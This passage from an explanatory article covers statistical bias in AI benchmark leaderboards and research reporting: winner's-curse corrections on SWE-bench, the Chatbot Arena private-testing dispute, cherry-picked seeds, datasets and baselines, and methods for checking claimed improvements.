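4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
5. Multiply by √(m/N), because the full benchmark is less noisy than the resamples.
6. Subtract the result from the score at that position on the real leaderboard.

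Steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula

adjustment(k) = √(m/N) × (1/B) × Σ (resample score − full score)

where B is the number of resamples and the sum runs over the models that finish in position k in each of them.

With 268 tasks per resample, the lucky model in the example still wins about 77% of the resamples, so the default of 0.9 removes only part of the problem. With 22 tasks it would win 58%, but resamples that small would also hide real differences, so 0.9 is a compromise.

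### How much the leaders' scores fall

In February 2026, the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Two entries tied for first place, solving 79.2% of the 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that the bias is 1.12 points for first place and smaller for second. They average the two figures because the leaders are tied, then subtract the result, 0.90 points, to get a corrected score of 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the bias would have been about 5 points. The estimated bias is much smaller because most entries are far behind the leaders and all attempted the same tasks.

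The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four more tasks solved, and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.90-point adjustment. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous record was also the highest of many scores, so the same kind of bias raised both numbers and partly cancels in the difference. A paired comparison of the old and new leaders would be a better test of improvement. But a leaderboard's record can keep rising without any progress, because more models join. With 10% disagreement, going from 10 equally good models to 20 raises the expected top score by 0.3 points.

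Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks, five of them versions of SWE-bench. The adjustment to the top position ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. These eight show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
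| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

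The two largest adjustments are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the leader's margin also matters. The pooled version of LiveBench has fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its adjustment is much smaller because its leader is well ahead.

If the gaps between models stay the same, halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the bias in the top score to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

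### Rank intervals and tiers

The same resamples show how uncertain the order is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. (Entries that tie in a resample share the credit.) An entry's 80% rank interval is the range of places it took after leaving out at most a tenth of the resamples at each end. This interval runs from 1st to 6th place for both leaders, and from 5th to 21st for the two entries tied for ninth.

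Xu and colleagues form tiers by working down the leaderboard from the top entry. Each entry joins the current tier if at least one position falls within both its interval and the intervals of all the entries already there. Otherwise, it starts a new tier. This rule prevents a chain of overlapping intervals from linking entries that are far apart. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place.

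Agents that share a tier may not be equally good, but the benchmark can't determine their order. The size of the top tier also depends on the confidence level, which is a matter of convention. It grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and to 29 with 99% intervals. A company choosing among these agents with no other information should still pick one with the top score. But it shouldn't expect that agent to solve 79.2% of similar tasks, and it shouldn't pay much more for it than for the one in fifth place.

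### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then looked at how the selected models scored on the other. Without the adjustment, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. With it, the error was 0.73 points. (Both figures are larger than they would be for the full benchmarks, because each half has only half the tasks.)

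The improvement was uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the winner's error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but the second-place score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, where each half had only 25 tasks, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after the adjustment. On the Tau2 airline tasks, the adjustment overshot by 1.6 points.

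The second check used 100 simulated benchmarks, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true scores were known. Before correction, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The methods left the following errors:

| Method | Average error left in the winner's score | Typical error of one corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Empirical-Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
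| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did badly because the 173 entries differ so much in ability that the method barely moved any of their scores. Splitting removed almost all the bias, but its corrections varied more. The last column, the root mean square error, matters most to someone reading a single leaderboard. The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85% of the bias, but a corrected score was still typically off by about 1.5 points, because no correction can remove the ordinary noise of a 500-task test.

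### Related tasks, unequal models and a changing leaderboard

The method treats tasks as independent, but the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same project vary together, the adjustment for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The tier may have shrunk partly because this version of the analysis doesn't use the smaller, noisier resamples. The estimate of the bias is much more dependable here than the size of the top tier. On the Tau2 telecom tasks, grouping by type of problem raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, but there were only three types, too few for a reliable estimate.

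The proof that the correction works assumes that models fall into clearly separated groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group. Real models are seldom exactly equal, so Xu and colleagues simulated two with close true accuracies, 50% and 50.5%, on 500 tasks. The winner's score was 1.23 points too high before the correction and 0.22 points too high after it. With accuracies of 50% and 60%, there was almost no bias to remove, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points, so it slightly penalizes a model that is clearly ahead.

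When the top models score close together, Xu and colleagues' adjustment is more likely to be too small than too large. They tried exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 when choosing m, and their default of 0.9 gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks. An exponent of 0.4 would have raised the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 to 1.91 points. In simulations, smaller exponents were more accurate when all the models were tied, and larger ones when the models were widely spaced.

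The calculation also assumes that the set of 173 entries is fixed, as if nobody had decided what to submit after seeing a score. This assumption is harder to check. On a public leaderboard, developers can adjust their systems in response to earlier results, or test many variants privately and submit only the best. The winner has then beaten more competitors than the leaderboard lists, and resampling the published results can't reveal how many. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive submissions, selective reporting and contamination (test questions leaking into training data) can add biases that their method doesn't cover.

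### Medical competitions with a second test set

A more direct check is to score the same entries on new data. The competition website Kaggle does this routinely. Entrants can see their scores on a public test set during a competition, but a private test set decides the final ranking.

In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) used the public and private scores from eight medical-imaging competitions. They measured evaluation noise by how widely the change from public to private score varied among entries, and compared it with the "winner gap", the difference between the best entry and the one at the edge of the top 10%. In five of the eight competitions, the noise was larger than the winner gap. In a sixth, which involved outlining collapsed lungs on X-rays, scores fell from the public set to the private set by more than the winner gap, a sign that entrants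 had fitted their systems too closely to the public set. Only two competitions had a winner gap larger than the noise.

Large prizes didn't prevent this. *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2021), an earlier version of the study, lists a lung-cancer competition with $1 million in prizes and 394 entries, where the winner's lead over the top-10% entry was well within the noise. But in a competition to outline nerves in ultrasound images, with 5,500 test images and 922 entries, the winner was clearly better than the top-10% entry.

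The comparison is strict in that a change between two test sets includes the random error of both, but lenient in that first place is closer to second place than to the edge of the top 10%. The 2022 paper also cites a broader analysis of Kaggle competitions, which suggests that overfitting to the public set is less of a problem with at least several thousand test examples.

A private test set guards against overfitting to the public one, but it doesn't remove the winner's curse. The winner is still chosen for having the highest of several hundred private scores, so an unbiased estimate of its performance would need a third set of data that wasn't used to choose it.

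## Reporting only the favourable variants, datasets and baselines

Private testing of model variants is only one way to select results before publication. Researchers make many choices between starting a project and publishing it, and each one is a chance to keep whatever looks best:

| What researchers select | What the reader sees | How the result shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant | One released model with one score | The score is higher than a typical variant's, partly through luck |
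| Random seed | One training run | The method looks better than its average run |
| Dataset | Wins on a few familiar datasets | A specialized method looks like a general winner |
| Metric | The measure on which the method leads | A trade-off looks like an improvement |
| Baseline | A lead over an old or untuned rival | The gain includes the rival's handicap |
| Whole study | Nothing, if the result was disappointing | The average published effect rises |

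Researchers can report selectively without being dishonest. A paper that introduces a method is easier to publish if the method outperforms the alternatives. By 2018, machine-learning researchers were warning that rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results, partly because of the field's incentives. Statisticians also report selectively when they test new methods on simulated data. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) quote Bradley Efron as saying that it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples".

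### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model, which rates players from their match results, turns the votes into scores. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52% of the time.

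Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025, and found unreleased models competing under code names. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, so their counts are estimates. They attributed 27 of the models to Meta, all tested in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper's conference abstract adds that one provider tested 27 variants and then published a single model, which took second place.

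Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by publishing only the best of several variants. Their paper gives two inconsistent answers. A summary box says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but the main text and the appendix say that 20 variants add about 50. The smaller figure agrees with the formula in the appendix, so it is the better one to use. The larger one may be left over from an earlier version of the simulation. The formula is

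gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

where N is the number of variants, σ_true is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σ_noise is the standard error of each measured score, about 347/√n after n votes. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ_noise is 6.3 points. If 50 variants are identical, the formula gives a gain of about 18 points, all of it luck.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejected the original claim. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with chance. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the effect of chance is a bias.

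The formula's own assumptions show how much this matters. The table divides the expected gain from testing 27 variants into its two parts, using 3,000 votes per variant and the exact expected maximum, which is somewhat smaller than the approximation √(2 ln N) implies:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Gain over the average variant | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
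| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants really differ more, choosing the best one produces a larger gain, and a smaller share of that gain is due to luck. LMArena is therefore right that a published score probably overstates that model's Arena rating by only a few points. But the 42-point gain is an advantage over a rival that submitted one model without testing alternatives. It is also weak evidence that the developer's models are better in general, because the developer chose the variant that these particular voters liked best.

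### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them.

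LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Each interval extends about 21 points either side of the score, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The experiment's point still holds, because a developer who submits two identical models and keeps the higher score gains about 6 points on average from noise alone. On a crowded leaderboard, that can move a model up a place or two.

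Both sides have something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and developed the Aya models. The paper discloses this affiliation and says that the project began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. LMArena, which was defending its own product, says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

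### More variants also bring more data

Besides selection, Singh and colleagues described another advantage of entering more variants. The developer collects more data, because it can see the user's prompt whenever one of its models takes part in a contest. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%.

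To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the win rate rose to 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement was specific to Arena-style prompts. LMArena objects that a language model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. The gap in win rates is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show how many points the same training would add on the leaderboard.

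The paper also criticizes how models leave the leaderboard. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the operators' code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one while users' prompts were changing altered the final ranking, because that model's score reflected only the older prompts.

### What the operators changed

In April 2025, just before the paper appeared, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the "experimental" Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was customized to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies.

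After the paper, LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Fresh votes correct for luck effectively because they weren't used to choose the model. If a model's score was 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 3,000 new votes would halve the error, and using only the new votes would remove it.

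Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated April 30, 2026, applies the label, now "preliminary", to every model first tested anonymously. If a model gets its score through an early release on the site, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. But developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished. The paper's most urgent recommendation was to publish every score, but the policy doesn't require this. An undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same arrangement. The changes therefore deal with the advantage gained by luck, but not the advantage gained by choosing among variants that really differ.

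### Picking the best seed

Researchers who train their own models can also report only the best of several random seeds. Suppose scores from the same training recipe vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five runs will then be about 1.2 points above the mean, on average. If the team reports that run and trains the rival method only once, the new method will appear about 1.2 points better on average, even when the two are equally good.

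As with the Arena variants, some of the excess may be real, since one of the five models may be better than the others. Anyone who downloads that model would then benefit, but another team that follows the published recipe with a new seed can expect only the average result.

### Four datasets out of thirteen

Researchers can bias a comparison even more by choosing which datasets to report. Suppose two equally good models each answer eight benchmarks of 500 questions and, as in the running example, disagree on 10% of the questions. If a team reports only the four benchmarks on which its own model did best relative to the other, its model will appear to be ahead by about 1 percentage point on average.

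This example involves only chance, but real methods also suit some data better than others. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how far a determined researcher could exploit that. Forecasting methods predict the next values in a series, such as monthly tourist numbers or hourly traffic. The researchers ran 13 methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on what they describe as 13 standard datasets (their table lists 14). They then ranked the methods on subsets of the datasets and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest.

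Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. A researcher free to choose any four could present 6 of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and 10 (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, those counts rise to 7 and 12. Informer, a deep-learning method which placed anywhere from first to last on single datasets, could still come first on five datasets chosen to favour it.

Using more datasets helps, but slowly. The abstract says that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, though the body of the paper doesn't explain how Roque and colleagues calculated this figure. Even with six datasets, a researcher could choose them to put any of 10 methods, out of 13, in the top three.

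These percentages describe what is possible, not what researchers do. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a method counts as a potential winner if it comes first in just one of those combinations. A researcher who chose four at random would get a noisy ranking, but it wouldn't systematically favour any method. The study also used ranks, so some of the winners may have led by very little. It still shows that a win on four datasets is weak evidence unless the paper explains why it used those four.

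Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, found a similar pattern in language models. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. A standard benchmark stops each team from choosing its own tasks, but the ranking still depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. In areas without agreed benchmarks, such as recommender systems, Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers can tailor the test to suit their model.

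### Choosing the metric

The same results can be a win or a loss depending on the metric. The fuzzer EcoFuzz, for instance, led on "paths" but not on code coverage. The choice between mean and median can also change the ranking. A model that is excellent at seven tasks and terrible at the eighth may lose to a mediocre all-rounder on the mean but beat it on the median.

The handling of failed runs is easier to overlook. Bartoš and colleagues describe statistical methods that sometimes fail to produce any answer, usually on the hardest datasets. Leaving those cases out of a method's average inflates its score, because the excluded cases are mostly hard ones. A coding agent's score would be inflated in the same way if its developers dropped the tasks on which it ran out of time. A paper can prevent this by reporting the number of failures and the result with failures counted as wrong.

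### Gains over weak baselines

Researchers usually know their own method better than its rivals and spend more time adjusting it. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* criticizes papers for crediting new model architectures with gains that come from tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and uses the default for the old one, the difference in results reflects the extra tuning as well as the quality of the methods.

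The error can accumulate across a literature. Suppose an old method scores 80% when properly tuned but 74% with its default settings. One team reaches 76% and reports a 2-point gain over the default. A second team takes 76% as its baseline and reaches 78%, and a third reaches 79.5%. The three papers report 5.5 points of progress, yet none of the new methods matches the old one when it is properly tuned. Larger tests would not reveal the problem, because with 7,800 questions each of these gains would almost certainly be significant.

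Armstrong and colleagues (2009) found a similar problem in research on document search published from 1998 onwards. According to Roque and colleagues' summary of the study, many papers reported significant improvements over weak baselines without exceeding earlier benchmarks. In the words of the study's title, these improvements "don't add up". *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) describes how the problem spreads when a method beats a weak baseline and later papers adopt that method as their own baseline.

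A more recent case comes from recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019) tried to reproduce neural methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded with 12. Simple techniques, such as recommending what similar users liked, could outperform 11 of the 12. None of the neural methods was consistently better than older learning-based ones. This is stronger evidence than pointing out missing error bars, because it shows that the claimed progress mostly disappeared when the old methods were compared fairly. However, the study covers only one field in one period, and doesn't imply that neural methods in general were no improvement.

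### Studies that nobody publishes

If a new method loses to every baseline, the team may drop the project without publishing the result, and other teams may try the same idea and fail. Published leads are therefore too large on average, as in the running example, even if every paper reports all its seeds, datasets and metrics.

Readers cannot detect selective reporting from a single paper because the missing results are in other people's unpublished files. Statistical methods can sometimes detect it across a whole literature from the pattern of published results.

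### Disclosure, preregistration and neutral tests

The simplest remedy is to report everything. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals, and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Researchers can do the equivalent in a paper by giving the number of seeds and settings tried for each method and reporting the average run along with the best. Readers who know that a score is the highest of 27 can allow for it. But a developer can avoid Arena's rules by running the same tests privately with paid raters, and nobody outside the company would know how many variants it had tried.

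Preregistration means publishing a plan before the experiment. For a machine-learning comparison, the plan would name the datasets, the metric, the baselines, the amount of tuning for each method and the number of seeds. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, which also ensures that they publish disappointing results. In machine learning, however, a team could run the comparison before registering it, because most benchmarks are already public and many experiments take only hours. A plan is more convincing when the test data don't exist yet, as in forecasting next month's values. Preregistration also doesn't correct for a weak baseline in the plan.

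A neutral comparison removes the motive to favour one method, because researchers who developed none of the methods choose the tests and tune every method with equal care. This deals with baselines better than preregistration does, but it is slow, brings little prestige and may come years after a method has become popular. Neutral researchers may also lack the skill to get the best out of each method, so it helps to let the developers check the settings before anyone sees the results.

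Bartoš and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark to make neutral comparison permanent. It starts with the methods, simulated datasets and performance measures already in the literature. Anyone who develops a new method runs it on all the existing datasets, and anyone who adds a dataset runs all the existing methods on it. Developers then no longer design the tests for their own methods, and they don't have to re-run their rivals' methods, which they might do badly. Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias.

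Such a benchmark would have revealed the lack of progress in document search much sooner, because it would have listed every new score beside the best old one. But developers can tune their methods to the overall ranking, and someone who adds many similar datasets can shift the averages. Somebody also has to maintain the benchmark and decide when to retire old tests. Developers can still withhold a bad score unless the rules require them to submit it.

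Some researchers object that these rules would hamper exploration. New ideas usually start out worse than mature methods, often work on only one kind of data, and improve because somebody tried 50 variants and dropped 49. Requiring a fixed plan and a win on every dataset would cause the field to discard many of these ideas. Dehghani and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks that average over many tasks favour all-rounders over models that do one thing very well.

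The objection is a good reason not to apply these rules to every experiment, but they should still apply to claims of superiority. Bartoš and colleagues intend their benchmarks mainly for late-stage, confirmatory work. A paper can present a result on one dataset as promising and say how many other datasets the team tried. If it claims that the method is better than its rivals, the team should rerun the chosen version against properly tuned baselines, on data not used in the search.

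## Checking one claimed improvement from the numbers in the paper

A results table doesn't reveal how many variants or datasets a team dropped, but it often contains enough to check whether chance alone could explain a gain. Suppose a paper on medical images claims that its new model, A, outperforms the best earlier one, B. The evidence is one row of a table, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.90 on a test set of 500 images. A reader can check the claim in five steps:

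1. Convert the accuracies into counts. Here, A got 455 images right and B got 450. (Because of rounding, the real gap could be anything from one image to nine.)
2. Work out the smallest and largest possible number of disagreements, meaning images that only one model got right.
3. Choose a plausible range between those limits.
4. Calculate the standard error, √((disagreement − gap²)/n), and compare the gap with it.
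5. Count the comparisons behind the claim, and use a stricter threshold if there are several.

A was right on five more images than B, so the models disagree on at least five images, or 1%. A failed on 45 images and B on 50. If no image defeated both, they disagree on 95 images, or 19%, which is the upper limit. The table shows what the row would mean at several levels of disagreement, with p-values from the exact version of McNemar's test:

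| Only A right | Only B right | Disagreement | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1% | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 15 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 45 | 19% | 1.95 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

Only the 5–0 split passes the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and the normal approximation behind that threshold is unreliable with only five disagreements. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided exact test, which would give a p-value of 0.03 for this split. But a one-sided test is appropriate only if the researchers decided in advance to look for a difference in one direction. A 5–0 split also requires A to be right on every image that B got right, which is unlikely for two separately trained models. The row is therefore weak evidence that A is better, however many images the two models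 disagree on.

### Narrowing the range

If the researchers have released their predictions, a reader can count the disagreements directly. Predictions on validation data are nearly as good. Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the agreement rates of SQuAD 2.0 models on validation and test data.

Otherwise, the reader has to estimate disagreement from similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. They therefore disagreed on 15% of the images rather than 38%, or about 40% as often. In the example row, independent errors would produce 17% disagreement, so the same ratio gives about 7%.

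Card and colleagues' minimum detectable effects imply a similar rate of disagreement on language benchmarks, about 6% on five test sets where the best model scored 91% to 92%.

Harder tests can produce much more disagreement. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines methods for choosing which frames of a long video to show a model answering questions about it. With 200 questions, its four comparisons had minimum detectable effects of 8.3 to 10.4 points, which implies disagreement on 18% to 28% of the questions. These effects are larger than the gains of 1 to 5 points that papers on such methods report.

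Related models probably disagree less often than unrelated ones, so a reader should assume a lower rate of disagreement when a paper compares two versions of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they usually choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. The tendency is stronger for accurate models and for models from the same developer.

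### Counting the comparisons

A claim that a model beats every rival can be checked against the second-best model alone, because it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A correction is necessary when a paper compares several pairs of models and picks out the significant differences.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) tested models on 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Gemini was right on 17 that Grok got wrong, and Grok was right on 6 that Gemini got wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Because this was one of four comparisons, the paper used the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni and multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, and so on. Gemini's lead over Grok had the second-smallest p-value, so the corrected value was 0.104, which is not significant.

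### The probability that the order is wrong

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, turned this kind of check into a Bayesian calculation and applied it to a whole conference. They define the probability of a false claim as the probability, given the published results, that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first.

Christodoulou and colleagues call the key quantity model congruence. For classification, where a model assigns each image to a category, it is the share of images that both models being compared got right. Papers seldom report it, so the researchers measured it by running five types of model on 12 medical-imaging tasks. The median was 0.67, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.47 to 0.83.

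The calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible division of images among "both right", "only A", "only B" and "both wrong" as equally likely. It then updates the prior with the reconstructed counts, draws many possible sets of true shares for the four groups from the updated distribution, and counts how often B is at least as good as A.

A reader can get the same answer without a simulation, because only the images on which the models disagree matter. If A alone was right on x images and B alone on y, the probability of a false claim is the chance of getting at least x + 1 heads in x + y + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the 20–15 split, that is at least 21 heads in 36 tosses, or 20%. For 50–45 it is 30%, and for 5–0 it is 2%. With a five-image lead, the probability is below 5% only if the models disagree on seven images or fewer.

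For segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, the usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap with a reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Congruence is then the correlation r between the two methods' scores on the same images. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores, the standard error of the gap is

√((s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)/n)

The probability of a false claim comes from comparing the gap between two methods with the standard error of that gap, using a t-distribution. Suppose the two methods are 0.01 apart on 62 images, with a correlation of 0.67. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) used a standard deviation of 0.197 when they reproduced the method in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. That value gives a standard error of 0.02 and a probability of 31%.

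The method is also available as an online calculator, Claims Reloaded, which lets a reviewer enter the published numbers by hand.

### What the method found in medical imaging

Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. The median gap between the top two methods was 0.01 for both tasks. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation, so the two examples above are typical.

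Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers reported enough information to calculate the probability of a false claim. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of these classification papers and 53% of these segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively.

A probability above 5% that B is at least as good as A means the evidence for A falls short of a conventional standard, though Claims Reloaded's *How does it work?* notes that the right threshold depends on the context. The 86% figure therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the classification claims are false. A 30% probability that B is at least as good, for example, leaves a 70% probability that A is better. The probability for B can't exceed 50% under this method, because A had the higher score.

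The classification figures are probably too high because of how the method handles accurate models. Two models with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.90 must both be right on at least 81% of the images, so their congruence cannot be 0.67. Whenever the two accuracies average more than 83.5%, Christodoulou and colleagues replace 0.67 with the nearest possible value, here 0.81, which assumes that the models never misclassify the same image. But models tend to misclassify the same difficult images, as the ImageNet comparison suggests.

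They repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of congruence and reached the same overall conclusion. This changes little for the example row. The lower quartile also becomes 0.81, and the upper quartile of 0.83 still implies 15% disagreement and a 28% probability of a false claim. At the more realistic 7% disagreement, the probability is 20%, which is still well above 5%. The finding that a typical classification claim lacks adequate support is therefore sound, but the share of papers above 30% is less reliable.

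The assumed disagreement rate also affects how many test images a paper needs. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a 0.01 gain in accuracy requires at least 4,000, eight times the median. About 1,900 images would bring the probability of a false claim below 5% if disagreement is 7%, and about 5,100 would if it is 19%. These sizes are enough to support a 0.01 gain that a paper has already measured, but they are too small for planning a new test, because a model that is truly 0.01 better would meet the 5% threshold only about half the time.

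### Averages over many tasks

Many papers rank models by their average score over several tasks. A reader who has the score for each task can then check whether the lead is broad or comes from a few of them. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three diagnostics:

- The standardised gap is the average gap between the models divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks. A value of 0.2 or less counts as a failure.
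- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It fails at 60% or less.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase or reverse the lead. It fails at 20% or less.

Suppose A beats B by 12 points on one task, 2 on another and 1 on each of two more, and loses by 1 point on each of the remaining six. Its average lead is 1 point. The standard deviation of the gaps is 4.0 points, so the standardised gap is 0.25, which narrowly passes. But A wins only 40% of the tasks, and removing the first of the ten tasks puts B ahead, so the breakdown point is 10%. Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the three diagnostics.

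Oh applied them to the top models on ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20, or the top 14 on two of them. (The ten come from seven projects, because Oh divided one by type of task and scored another with two error measures.) Overall, 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile. These five leaderboards show the range:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Small gap | Few wins | Easily reversed | Fragile |
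|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The two forecasting rows use the same models and data. Squaring the errors gives more weight to a few bad forecasts, so a single unusual dataset can decide the ranking. Fragile comparisons were also more common among top-ranked models. On HELM MMLU, 53% of comparisons among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. Among the top 20, the rate was higher with all 57 subjects (39%) than with 7 (30%).

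A fragile ranking can still be correct. If each task in the ten-task example had a million questions, there would be almost no doubt that A has the higher average on those tasks, but the comparison would still be fragile because A's lead depends on one task. A would be the better choice for a user who cares mainly about that task. Oh acknowledges that the diagnostics can't show whether a failure comes from weak evidence or from a benchmark that combines very different abilities.

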